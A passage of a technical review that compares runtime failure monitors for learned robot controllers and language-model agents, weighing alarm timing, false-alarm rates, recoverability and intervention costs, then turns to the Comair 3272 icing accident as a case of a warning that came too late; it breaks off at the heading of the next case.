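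They also measured how delaying a correction affects success. In a task with a cube, the robot succeeded in 37.8 per cent of attempts without correction, 43.2 per cent when correction began after one block, and 41.0 per cent when it began after four. The additional fifteen steps of delay removed two-fifths of the benefit. This comes closer than detection delay to measuring whether an alarm is early enough, but the result applies only to this task and this form of correction.

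### Why CUSUM failed in one study and worked in another

CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95 per cent of Hong's cases without drift. If these cases lasted 700 steps and the false alarms came at a constant rate, they averaged at least one every 230 steps or so. Yang (2026) reports a much better result in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*. Yang used CUSUM with a DreamerV3 agent that controlled a simulated walker, and doubled gravity partway through. In three runs, the detector fired 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarm before it.

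Yang set the slack to 0.5 and the threshold to 8, both in standard deviations of the normal signal. If readings are independent and Gaussian and the baseline is correct, these settings produce a false alarm roughly once every 6,000 to 19,000 readings, depending on the approximation. Small departures from these assumptions make false alarms much more frequent. If normal errors average 0.4 standard deviations above the baseline, a false alarm comes every 120 to 170 readings, which is enough to reproduce Hong's result. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors also shortens the interval to the low hundreds, even if the baseline is correct.

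Differences in what each detector monitored and how its designers calibrated it could therefore account for the disagreement.

| Study | Signal | Baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittag and colleagues | One deviation measure per step | Fixed average from fault-free flights | High percentile of the detector's scores in fault-free flights |
| Yang | The world model's training loss, every 100 frames | Average of the last 100 values | Fixed at 8 |
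| Li and colleagues (likelihood ratio) | Directed score at every transition | Fault-free runs, with a correction for correlated errors | Set for the intended false-alarm rate |

Yang's choices avoid both problems. The moving baseline follows slow changes in the loss, so it seldom lies far below the normal level. Taking one value per 100 frames should also make successive values less correlated than errors from consecutive steps, although Yang smooths them lightly.

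These choices also limit what the detector can catch. A detector that takes a reading every 100 frames can't respond to a fault like the one that brought down Hopper in 25 steps. The moving baseline also absorbs slow drift. It lags about 55 readings behind the newest value, so a steady drift must exceed about 0.009 standard deviations per reading before the total tends to rise. A drift of one standard deviation per 11,000 frames would stay below that limit indefinitely.

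Yang's detector also uses a different signal, the loss that the agent computes as it continues to train. A world model that no longer trains, like Hong's, has no such loss. Yang first tried the one-step surprise on fresh data, which is closer to Hong's signal, but found it too weak and noisy to trigger the detector reliably.

The absence of false alarms in Yang's three runs is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Each run had about 40,000 frames before gravity changed, which gave about 340 readings after the detector's warm-up period, or about 1,000 across all three runs. Even if the detector averaged one false alarm every 340 readings, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three runs.

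In LunarLander, Mittag and colleagues set CUSUM's threshold using its scores on fault-free flights, which guards against constant false alarms but can make the threshold very high. The detector's average AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, and its average delay was 146 steps. Even in fault-free flights, later scores tended to exceed earlier ones, with an AUROC of 0.637. A fixed baseline would produce this pattern if normal errors grew as the lander approached the ground, because CUSUM would add up the difference as though it were a fault.

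The likelihood-ratio test of Li and colleagues accumulates evidence much as CUSUM does, but its false-alarm rate stayed at the intended level after the correction for correlated errors. Accumulating evidence therefore doesn't by itself cause constant false alarms on a learned model's errors. Hong's result more likely came from a poor baseline, correlated errors or an uncalibrated threshold, but the false-alarm rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

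A recalibrated CUSUM might still be too slow for Hopper, because a higher threshold delays the alarm. There is also little evidence so far that CUSUM detects slow drift well in learned controllers. Yang tested only sudden changes, and in OOD-RL-Bench CUSUM did not give the best separation for gradual drift, although its designers expected it to suit that fault.

### Robots that fail without an injected fault

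A robot that picks up objects often fails without any fault in its sensors or motors. It may close its gripper just beside a can, or put a book on a divider instead of in the slot. Many newer monitors for such robots look for signs of failure in the policy's internal activity or proposed actions, rather than predicting the next observation.

SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a monitor for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. It reads the model's internal activity and learns from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this training has a weakness, because it labels every step of a failed run a failure, including the correct movements before anything went wrong.

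Their own monitor, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same whole-run labels differently. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. It also finds the step where the score rises most sharply, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. The monitor can therefore learn roughly when a failure begins without anyone labeling that moment.

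Both monitors raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies during a run. Park and colleagues calibrated this threshold on successful runs, aiming for false alarms in at most 15, 20 or 25 per cent of them, and averaged the results over the three settings. They used GPT-5.2, a language model that can analyse images, to mark the onset of failure in the video of each failed run. The lag is the time from this onset to the alarm, as a share of the run's length.

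They tested two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0, on ten simulated household tasks, some of which the monitors had not seen in training. Hide-and-Seek fired slightly before the marked onset in all four settings:

| Policy and tasks | Lead of Hide-and-Seek's alarm (share of run) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, seen tasks | 0.042 | 0.852 |
| OpenVLA, unseen tasks | 0.019 | 0.834 |
| π0, seen tasks | 0.078 | 0.885 |
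| π0, unseen tasks | 0.052 | 0.892 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm. In three of the four settings, SAFE-MLP, a version of SAFE built on a simple feed-forward network, raised its alarm after the failure began. With OpenVLA on unseen tasks, the delay was 27.2 per cent of the run's length. Failures under OpenVLA began on average 40 per cent of the way through the run, so a typical alarm would have come about two-thirds of the way through.

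Park and colleagues attribute the late alarms to SAFE-MLP's training. Its score accumulates over the run and its training target weights later steps more heavily, so the score tends to be highest near the end no matter when the failure began. SAFE-LSTM, a version whose network has a memory of earlier steps, fired earlier on average, but with more variation and lower accuracy.

On unseen tasks, the large gap with OpenVLA is much better evidence that the two monitors differ than the gap with π0. With π0, SAFE-MLP was late by only 0.052 (standard deviation 0.154), and Hide-and-Seek's lead was 0.052 (standard deviation 0.093).

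False alarms that happen to precede a failure may also account for part of a small lead. Suppose a fifth of normal runs produce a false alarm, and failing runs produce them at the same rate before anything goes wrong. If the failure begins 40 per cent of the way through a run, about 9 per cent of failing runs would have a false alarm before it, early by about 0.2 of the run on average. Even if every other alarm came exactly when the failure began, the mean lead would be 0.017, close to the 0.019 measured with OpenVLA on unseen tasks.

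The lag also excludes failures the monitor missed, because they have no alarm time. A monitor that caught only the most obvious failures could therefore look fast.

The lag compares the time of an alarm with the onset label, which is an observer's judgement of when things went wrong. Even if the label is perfectly accurate, the lag does not measure the survival gap or the distance from the recoverability horizon, because the onset is not a physical deadline. A robot that misses a can may have plenty of time to try again, so an alarm after the onset could still be useful. But if a robot has begun to push a glass off a table, it may already be too late to save the glass when the first visible sign appears.

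Computing time can also delay an alarm. Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with a monitor that asks a vision-language model to judge the video at every step. Each judgement took 2.3 seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. A robot that acts ten times a second would take 23 more steps before the judgement arrived. The slower monitor's balanced accuracy was also lower, at 0.712 compared with 0.843.

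### Requiring both signals or accepting either

FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain.

The method measures unfamiliarity with two networks that process the policy's internal summary of its observations. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its output on successful runs. The second network matches the first closely on familiar observations but poorly on new ones, so a large difference between their outputs indicates novelty.

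FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many action sequences from the policy in the same situation and calculating their entropy, a measure of how widely they scatter. Variance would be misleading because a policy may have learned two good ways round an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The sampled actions would then differ greatly even though the policy's uncertainty is low. Entropy stays fairly low when the actions form a few tight clusters.

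FIPER adds up each score over a short window and compares each total with a threshold. The experiments also included a version that raises an alarm when either total exceeds its threshold. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks.

| Condition for an alarm | Type of threshold | Mean alarm time (share of maximum run length) | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
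|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Constant | 0.45 | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal | Constant | 0.20 | 93% | 57% |
| Both signals | Separate value for each time step | 0.30 | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal | Separate value for each time step | 0.02 | 100% | 95% |

With a constant threshold, accepting either signal brought the average alarm forward from 45 to 20 per cent of the maximum run length, but false alarms rose from 13 to 57 per cent. The last row shows that an alarm time means little on its own, because a monitor that fires almost immediately in nearly every run catches all the failures but gives no useful information.

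Changing the threshold has a similar effect to changing the condition. When FIPER required both signals, replacing the constant threshold with one calibrated separately for each time step led to earlier alarms, more detected failures and more false alarms. No two rows have the same false-alarm rate, so the table can't show which condition gives earlier warnings at a fixed rate. Still, the setup in the third row looks better than the one in the second for most purposes, because it catches almost as many failures with far fewer false alarms, although its alarms come later by a tenth of the maximum run length.

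Waiting for both signals delayed the alarm by similar amounts in two real-robot tasks, but improved accuracy much more in one than in the other. When a robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape, action uncertainty alone raised the alarm after 13 per cent of the maximum time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Requiring both signals delayed the alarm to 33 per cent and raised the accuracy only to 0.85. When a robot had to push a chair, novelty alone raised the alarm at 11 per cent, with an accuracy of 0.80. Requiring both signals delayed the alarm to 27 per cent and raised the accuracy to 0.96.

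The false-alarm rates also exceeded the design limit. The constant threshold is guaranteed to set off an alarm in at most a chosen share of successful runs, and that limit averaged 5.5 per cent over the settings tested. The measured rate was 13 per cent even when FIPER required both signals. The guarantee applies only to new runs that resemble the calibration runs, but the tests deliberately varied the objects' sizes and positions. FIPER also calibrated its novelty detector on the same runs used to train it, which the proof does not allow.

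Alarm times for FIPER count from the start of the run, since nobody marked when each failure began. An alarm at 30 per cent may precede the robot's first mistake or follow it. The study also reports time-weighted accuracy, which Park and colleagues adopted for Hide-and-Seek:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average credit over failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm).

An alarm at time t in a failed run of length T scores 1 − t/T, and a missed failure scores 0. A monitor that never fires and one that fires at the start of every run both score 0.5 overall. FIPER averaged 0.65 across its five tasks.

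This score is higher for earlier alarms, even when there is nothing yet to detect. With OpenVLA, a monitor that fired exactly at the marked onset of every failure, and never in a successful run, would score only about 0.80, because failures began 40 per cent of the way through on average. Hide-and-Seek scored 0.66 on both seen and unseen tasks. The same monitor would score higher on tasks where robots fail sooner, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. The same alarm also scores higher if the failed run continues for longer after the mistake.

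## Whether an alarm leaves time to act: experiments that replay failed episodes

In a simulator, researchers can return repeatedly to the moment an alarm sounded and try different actions to see whether anyone could still have prevented the failure. The alarm times in the tests above don't show this, because a recording contains the outcome of only one course of action.

### Going back to a saved moment

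*RESCUE*, a study from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, used this approach on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. In the main tests, each model attempted 481 variants of simulated manipulation tasks, with added difficulties such as sensor noise, and had 220 steps to finish each one. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 and π0.5 failed 55.

The simulator saved the complete state of the robot, its surroundings and the policy each time the policy issued a new batch of movements, which was every 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and every 10 for π0.5. The researchers later restored these states and tried two interventions. "Carrying on" let the policy resume. The scripted recovery froze the arm, lowered it and opened the gripper if the last gripper command met a set condition, then pulled the arm back. This took 20 or 30 steps, and the policy then resumed.

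The study added small random errors to the arm's movements so that the replays would differ, since an exact replay of the robot carrying on would only repeat the failure. It ran 128,340 replays, including extra tests under easier conditions and with a weakened policy. It also checked that restoring a state recreated the original situation. In all 3,000 test replays, the robot's joints moved exactly as they had in the recording.

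### The recoverability horizon

Let Q(t, a) be the probability that intervention a, started from the state at step t, completes the task in the time left. If A is the set of available interventions, the best chance of success at step t is

V(t) = the largest Q(t, a) for any a in A,

and the recoverability horizon is

H = the latest saved step t at which V(t) ≥ τ.

The main analysis set τ to 0.5. If V(t) never reaches 0.5, the run has no horizon, and no alarm could have come early enough for these interventions.

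The researchers estimated each probability from four replays, or from sixteen where the result was close to the limit. They estimated cautiously, counting a state as recoverable only if about three of four replays succeeded, or ten of sixteen. When they repeated the analysis for 20 failures with 32 replays of every state, the same failures had a horizon as before, but the horizon for carrying on moved in three of the 20 and the horizon for the scripted recovery moved in one.

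Adding an intervention to A either leaves the horizon unchanged or makes it later. The horizon also depends on the time limit. At step 180, a robot has 40 steps left, but a successful attempt by OpenVLA-OFT typically takes 97, so a robot that has just lost its object may count as beyond recovery only because too little time remains. In a side test, π0.5 received a fresh time allowance after each intervention. The horizon moved later by a median of 30 steps, and 29 of the 55 failures changed classification.

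The chance of recovery can also rise and fall during a failure, as it did with the scripted recovery in 8 of the 20 closely studied failures. An alarm before the horizon can therefore come when the recovery would fail, even though it would work a little later.

### How many failures were recoverable

| Policy and condition | Failures | Recoverable by carrying on | Recoverable by scripted recovery |
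|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, main tests | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, main tests | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate added noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong added noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the main tests with OpenVLA-OFT, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable when either intervention was allowed. The median horizon was step 44 when carrying on was the only option and step 64 when the recovery script was also allowed. These medians cover different sets of failures, so their difference understates the script's effect. Among the 13 failures that had a horizon under each intervention, the horizon was a median of 40 steps later with the script than with carrying on, although it was earlier in two of them.

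The script did not help π0.5 overall. The median horizon was step 90 when the robot carried on and step 70 when the script ran. In the two conditions with added noise, fewer failures were recoverable with the script than without it. A robot with a reasonable chance of succeeding by itself can lose that chance when a script uses up 20 or 30 steps and moves its arm.

In 52 of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures, the policy never had an even chance of succeeding by carrying on from any saved state. It probably couldn't do many of these task variants reliably, in which case nothing went wrong at a particular moment that a detector could have caught. Where there was a horizon for carrying on, it came a median of 7 steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the robot dropped an object. A monitor that waits for a visible drop would therefore usually fire long after the run had become likely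 to fail.

### Late alarms and chance

The study tested four kinds of monitor. One timed how long the gripper had gone without moving more than a centimetre, another measured the jerkiness of the commands, and a third measured disagreement among actions sampled from π0.5. The fourth, modelled on SAFE, used OpenVLA-OFT's internal activity. None compared predictions with observations, so the results are only indirect evidence about prediction-error monitors.

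When the only option was to carry on, each monitor fired late, meaning after the horizon, in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. But an alarm at a random step was also late in about 73 per cent of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, because the horizons came so early that most of each run lay after them. With a horizon at step 44, for example, a random alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being late. In the main OpenVLA-OFT tests, the SAFE-style monitor's timing was within the range expected of random alarms.

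An alarm that comes too late for the agent to succeed by carrying on may still be useful, because the scripted recovery could save some of those runs.

### The cost of acting on an alarm

An alarm can come in time and still not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* calculates when acting is worthwhile for the simplest response, which is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. It measures cost in resets and sets the cost of each step, c, so that a typical successful run costs 0.1 resets. For OpenVLA-OFT, such a run takes 97 steps, so c = 0.1/97 = 0.00103.

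Acting on alarms saves money only if the share of successful runs with a false alarm stays below

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × h × c × (T_fail − t_hit) / [1 + c × (t_false − T_success) + C].

Here p is the share of runs that fail, and h is the share of failures that set off an alarm. T_fail is the length of a failed run, and t_hit is the average time at which an alarm goes off in a failed run. T_success is how long the successful runs that the monitor interrupts would normally last, and t_false is the average time at which it interrupts them. C is the average time needed to complete a task without a monitor, including resets after failed attempts.

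For the monitor that counted steps without progress, the numbers from the main OpenVLA-OFT tests give:

failures per successful run = 0.1372 / 0.8628 = 0.159

average saving per failure = 0.879 × 0.00103 × (220 − 133.0) = 0.079 resets

cost of a false alarm = 1 + 0.00103 × (61.9 − 116.0) + 0.297 = 1.24 resets

f* = 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24 = 0.0101, or 1.01 per cent.

The researchers set the threshold to give false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, but the measured rate on new runs was 7.25 per cent, about seven times the break-even rate. Acting on the alarms raised the average number of resets per completed task from 0.297 to 0.381. With π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45 per cent and the measured rate was 7.04 per cent.

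A perfect detector would catch every failure at step 0 (h = 1, t_hit = 0) and save all 220 steps of each failed run. Those steps are equivalent to only 0.227 resets, while each false alarm still wastes the equivalent of about 1.24. Successful runs outnumber failures by more than six to one, so interrupting about 2.9 per cent of them cancels the savings. Depending on when the false alarms come, this break-even rate is between 2.78 and 3.32 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and between 2.02 and 2.39 per cent for π0.5.

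The saving is small because every failure in these tests was a timeout. A run needs a reset whether it times out or the monitor stops it, so the alarm saves only the time between the alarm and the timeout. If each undetected failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, adding this damage to both the saving and C would raise the break-even rate from 1.01 to about 10.9 per cent. The same monitor, with its 7.25 per cent of false alarms, would then be worthwhile. It would break even if the damage were equivalent to about 0.6 resets.

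### When a monitor paid

A monitor can save more resets when failures are common. In the conditions with added noise, the SAFE-style monitor reduced resets in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a condition where 34 per cent of runs failed. But frequent failures do not guarantee a saving. Under the strongest noise, the monitor that counted steps without progress added 0.26 resets per task. Its false-alarm rate of 9.68 per cent was close to the rate at which a perfect detector would break even, but it missed some failures and caught others late.

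Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset also reduced the overhead, by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the main tests. The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise overhead, and in five of eight cases the resulting monitor never fired on the test runs. A timer that stopped each OpenVLA-OFT run at step 168 added 0.004 resets per task, compared with 0.084 for the monitor that counted steps without progress.

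On standard measures of accuracy and timing, the monitors did better than their reference levels in 61 of 75 comparisons, but they did not reduce cost relative to doing nothing in any of the 15 cost comparisons. The 75 comparisons share many of the same runs, so they are not independent tests.

Run length explains much of the difference. All 262 failures in the study lasted exactly 220 steps, so counting steps alone separated them perfectly from the successes (AUROC 1.000). Scoring only an early part of each run lowered the AUROC of the monitor that counted steps without progress from 0.979 to 0.637.

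The study chose its penalties rather than measuring them, although halving the time penalty or multiplying it by five did not make that monitor worthwhile for OpenVLA-OFT. All the tests were in simulation. Real robots add delays, contact forces and damage, and some failures, such as a fall, do not leave 220 steps in which to intervene.

### Repairs within a batch of movements

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that does use prediction error, combined with a much smaller intervention than a reset. The simulated kitchen robot commits to 50 movements at a time, which take five seconds, and its policy receives no new images until they are finished. If an object slips from the gripper after one second, the robot carries on as though it were still holding it.

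The monitor keeps running during those five seconds. A world model predicts features of the next images from the latest image and the remaining movements, and a second network turns a series of prediction errors into a risk score. When the score exceeds a threshold, the policy computes new movements for the rest of the batch. This takes about 0.3 seconds, or three steps, during which the robot continues with the old movements.

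Liu and colleagues define the irreversibility time as the earliest time after which none of their tested repairs can restore success. An alarm is timely if it comes after the disturbance begins and the new movements can start before the irreversibility time:

effective lead = irreversibility time − (alarm time + time needed to compute the repair).

Unlike the recoverability horizon, this subtracts the delay before the repair begins and sets no minimum probability that the repair will work.

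The researchers disturbed the robot in 1,080 runs, for instance by pushing it or moving an object. They compared several monitors, each calibrated to fire in about 5 per cent of runs that would succeed anyway.

| Monitor | Timely alarms (share of failing runs) | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| World model that receives the planned movements | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Classifier that reads the policy's internal features | 68.6% | 43.7% |
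| World model that receives only images | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| World model trained with mismatched movements | 37.9% | 31.0% |

A prediction-error monitor can therefore fire early enough to help, at least for sudden disturbances in simulation. Its effective lead was 13.2 steps, or about 1.3 seconds. The monitor needed the robot's upcoming movements as input, because without them it could not distinguish the expected effects of those movements from an unexplained change.

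With a lead that short, the speed of the repair matters. The robot succeeded in 55.8 per cent of disturbed runs when new movements were available instantly, 47.6 per cent when they were delayed by three steps, and 31.4 per cent when they were delayed by ten. Ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next batch of movements gave 34.0 per cent, which was better than responding with a ten-step delay.

Runs often failed even after a timely alarm. A single repair rescued only 16.9 per cent of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and it caused failure in 2.8 per cent of those that would have succeeded. The success rate rose to 47.6 per cent partly because the monitor could trigger further repairs. The irreversibility time is a generous deadline because it requires only that some tested repair can still work, even if the one actually used is unlikely to.

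The results for severe disturbances also suggest caution about the 77.9 per cent figure. Under severe disturbances, 82.0 per cent of alarms counted as timely, but only 42.1 per cent of runs counted as recoverable. An alarm cannot be timely in a run that was never recoverable, so these two percentages probably refer to different sets of runs or different moments within them.

Liu and colleagues also examined 140 disturbed runs that failed despite the monitor. A late or missed alarm was the main cause in 31.4 per cent of them. In another 23.6 per cent, the situation was beyond repair before new movements could begin. A faster detector might help with the first group and perhaps some of the second. Most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as a bad plan from the policy after a correct alarm.

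### Interventions that spoil successful runs

Software agents built on language models rarely face a physical deadline as short as 1.3 seconds, but interventions can spoil their work too. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the run would fail. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. They then let it interrupt three agents whenever its predicted probability of failure exceeded 60 per cent. An interruption either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Each agent could take up to 15 actions per task and receive up to three interruptions.

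The table shows the best result from four versions of the intervention on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulated household.

| Agent | Questions, no intervention | Questions, best intervention | Household, no intervention | Household, best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
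| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

No version improved any agent's results on the questions, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 percentage points with every version. The gains on the household tasks were small, and the gain for Qwen-3-8B was close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

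change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a trial on 50 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 per cent of the time, with r about 12 per cent and d about 56 per cent. Intervention should therefore help only if the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The best version gained 4.7 in that trial. However, the agent succeeded at only about five of the 50 tasks in each run of the trial, so the estimate of d rests on very few cases.

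The same formula explains why the kitchen robot benefited. On runs without added disturbances, it failed 38.6 per cent of the time, and the repairs had an r of 21.6 per cent and a d of 2.7 per cent. At those rates, repairs should help whenever the robot fails more than about 11 per cent of the time. The formula predicts a gain of 6.7 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues measured 7.5.

Better prediction would have helped the language-model agents only modestly. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that success on the questions would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points if the predictor interrupted only runs that were going to fail. Running each agent twice and always picking the better answer would add 6.7 to 11.0 points. A predictor with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate than one with 0.6 billion.

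An early alarm leaves more time to act, but a false one can disrupt more of a run that was going well. Earlier interruptions were often worse. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the agent's first or second step, when it already had the right answer. Undoing its first action could lead the agent to abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered further interruptions. With a rule that allowed interruptions only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 53 per cent of the questions, about the same as with the predictor at its best threshold (54 per cent). Both rates were below the 57 per cent that the agent achieved alone.

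### Predicting whether help will work

Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still need different responses. A stronger model could take over one run and finish the task, while the other can no longer be finished by anyone, so stopping it wastes the least effort. A monitor that reports only the probability of failure gives both runs the same score.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured the loss this causes. They replayed household tasks to a chosen step and, from the same state, tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. They then trained controllers to choose one of these actions based on what the agent had done so far, without first trying the alternatives. Regret is the average difference in value between the action a controller chose and the best of the three actions.

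The controller had a regret of 0.513 when it was trained to predict failure. When it was trained to predict the value of handing over instead, with the same inputs, learning method and decision rule, its regret fell to 0.094. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent and quitting was best in 48 per cent. The two kinds of state were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them.

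Calibrating the agent's confidence score did not help either. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the runs that score 0.7 fail. A standard correction reduced the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged. The correction changes the scores but keeps the states in the same order, so a threshold can divide the states only in the same ways as before.

A live test on 300 new household tasks used GPT-5.4, a stronger language model, as the expert. A controller trained on the results of handing over handed over in 35 per cent of tasks and succeeded in 45 per cent. A controller that responded to predicted failure handed over in 48 per cent and succeeded in 37 per cent. Handing over every task at the start gave a success rate of 40 per cent.

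The size of the benefit depends on how much the available help can achieve. On two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer, regret fell by just 0.029 and 0.019, and the second reduction could be due to chance. The live test doesn't show how much of the gain in overall value came from better handovers and how much from quitting hopeless tasks sooner.

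### What an accurate predictor has learned

A predictor can also be accurate because it recognises hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied 3,492 attempts by seven language models to fix software problems. Failure predictors that read an agent's work in progress had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed to fix the same problem reached 0.92. The predictors' scores added nothing measurable beyond the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model. Similarly, a high AUROC in the robot tests came from run length rather than signs of trouble in the run.

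Such a predictor is poorly suited to deciding when to try again. In a separate set of repeated attempts, the same model often solved a problem on one attempt and failed it on another, so a second try had a real chance of success. But the alarms mostly picked out hard problems, where a second try is least likely to help. Shi and Assunção cite a monitor called Fail-Fast, which restarts the agent after an alarm and raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. It did save computing by cutting the text the agents processed by 14.6 to 20.4 per cent, with false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026).

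## Accidents and incidents in which the warning came too late

Investigators usually cannot rerun an accident, but flight recorders and vehicle logs often establish the order of events to within a fraction of a second. These records show whether a warning came before or after the loss of control, and how much time the pilot or driver had. Few of the systems in these cases used a learned world model. Their alarms relied on fixed thresholds, filters and human observers, so the cases are evidence about the timing of alarms in general, not about prediction error as a signal.

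### Comair 3272: an autopilot that masked the ice

On 9 January 1997, a Comair turboprop approaching Detroit rolled almost upside down and crashed, killing all 29 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the wings. Air traffic control had told the crew to slow to 150 knots. The autopilot was flying a left turn at a constant altitude but did not control engine power, so the pilots had to control the airspeed.

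The flight recorder shows the autopilot turning the control wheel to the right, against the turn, while the aircraft kept rolling to the left.

| Seconds from autopilot disconnection | Bank to the left | Control wheel | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 22° | Roughly centred, moving right | 155 |
| −11 | 27° | 5–6° right | 152 |
| −1 | 38° | 19° right | 147 |
| 0 | 45° | 18° right | 146 |
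| +2 | 140° | 19° left | Not stated |

The autopilot normally limited bank to about 27° in this mode. It turned the wheel further and further to the right, which masked the effect of the ice, as feedback controllers tend to do with a growing fault. When the bank passed 45°, the autopilot disconnected as designed. The wheel swung back to the left, and the aircraft was nearly inverted within two seconds. The pilots reacted within a second but could not recover, and the recording ended about 16 seconds after the disconnection.

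The stall warning gave the crew no useful advance notice. The warning, a stick shaker, vibrates the control column when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) reaches about 10°. Without ice, this aircraft's wing stalls at 18°. But in wind-tunnel tests, a wing section with a thin layer of rough ice and a small ridge stalled at angles as low as 5° or 6°, so an iced wing could stall before the warning activated.

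The accounts differ slightly on when the shaker started. The NTSB's history of the flight places it at about the moment of disconnection, while its analysis places it after the roll upset. *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, mentions it just before the disconnection. In every version, the bank was already extreme and the crew had almost no time to respond.

Some aircraft lower the warning threshold in icing conditions. On the ATR 42 and 72, also turboprops, switching on the anti-icing system lowers it from 12.5° to 7.5°. The same 5° reduction on the Comair aircraft would have put the threshold at about 5°, roughly where the iced section stalled in the tunnel, so the margin could still have been close to zero. Lowering the threshold with a switch also depends on the crew noticing the ice. The Comair pilots had not turned on the inflatable boots that break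 ice off the wings, and the NTSB thought they had probably not noticed any significant build-up.

### The warning that could have come eight seconds earlier

The aircraft had a second alarm, a recorded voice that called out "bank angle". Its manufacturer originally set the threshold at 40° for most of the flight. The FAA required 50°, because its staff expected the lower threshold to cause too many nuisance warnings during training manoeuvres. The autopilot disconnected at 45°, so the alarm could not warn of a steepening bank while the autopilot was still flying.

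However, the original setting would hardly have helped. The bank passed 30° about eight seconds before the disconnection but didn't pass 40° until about 0.3 seconds before it. The manufacturer told investigators that it could easily set the threshold to 30° or 35° with the autopilot on and 50° with it off. A threshold that depends on the current activity would also have suited the robot arm whose normal error peaked while it fetched a ball.

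Eight seconds might have been enough. Simulator tests after the accident indicated that the pilots could have prevented the loss of control by reducing the angle of attack during most of the roll, even up to the disconnection. The recoverability horizon for that response therefore lay close to the disconnection. Official guidance on autopilot malfunctions treats three seconds as a reasonable delay before a pilot acts in normal climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres. A 30° alarm would have left more time than either, and the NTSB concluded that a warning at the autopilot's bank limit might have let the crew avoid the upset.

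The detector in this case appears to have been slower than necessary. The control wheel had been moving against the turn for 14 seconds, and the bank had exceeded the autopilot's limit for about nine. Nobody measured how often a 30° alarm would fire on normal flights, but an autopilot that normally limits bank to about 27° should seldom exceed 30°, except perhaps in turbulence.

The crew of Westair flight 7233, on the same type of aircraft, did recover. The pilots felt a shudder and switched off the autopilot themselves before the aircraft reached an unusual attitude, so they were already flying by hand when it rolled from side to side and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude. The comparison is imperfect because the Westair crew had also turned on the de-icing boots, but it supports the NTSB's recommendation that turboprop crews fly by hand whenever they activate anti-ice systems,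 so that they can feel the effects of ice.

An earlier stall warning would also have carried a risk. On the Comair aircraft, the stick shaker also disconnects the autopilot, so an earlier warning would have released the control wheel earlier. The crew could probably have handled the shallower bank at that point more easily, but they would still have taken over without having felt the forces build.

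### American Eagle 4184: a sudden reversal

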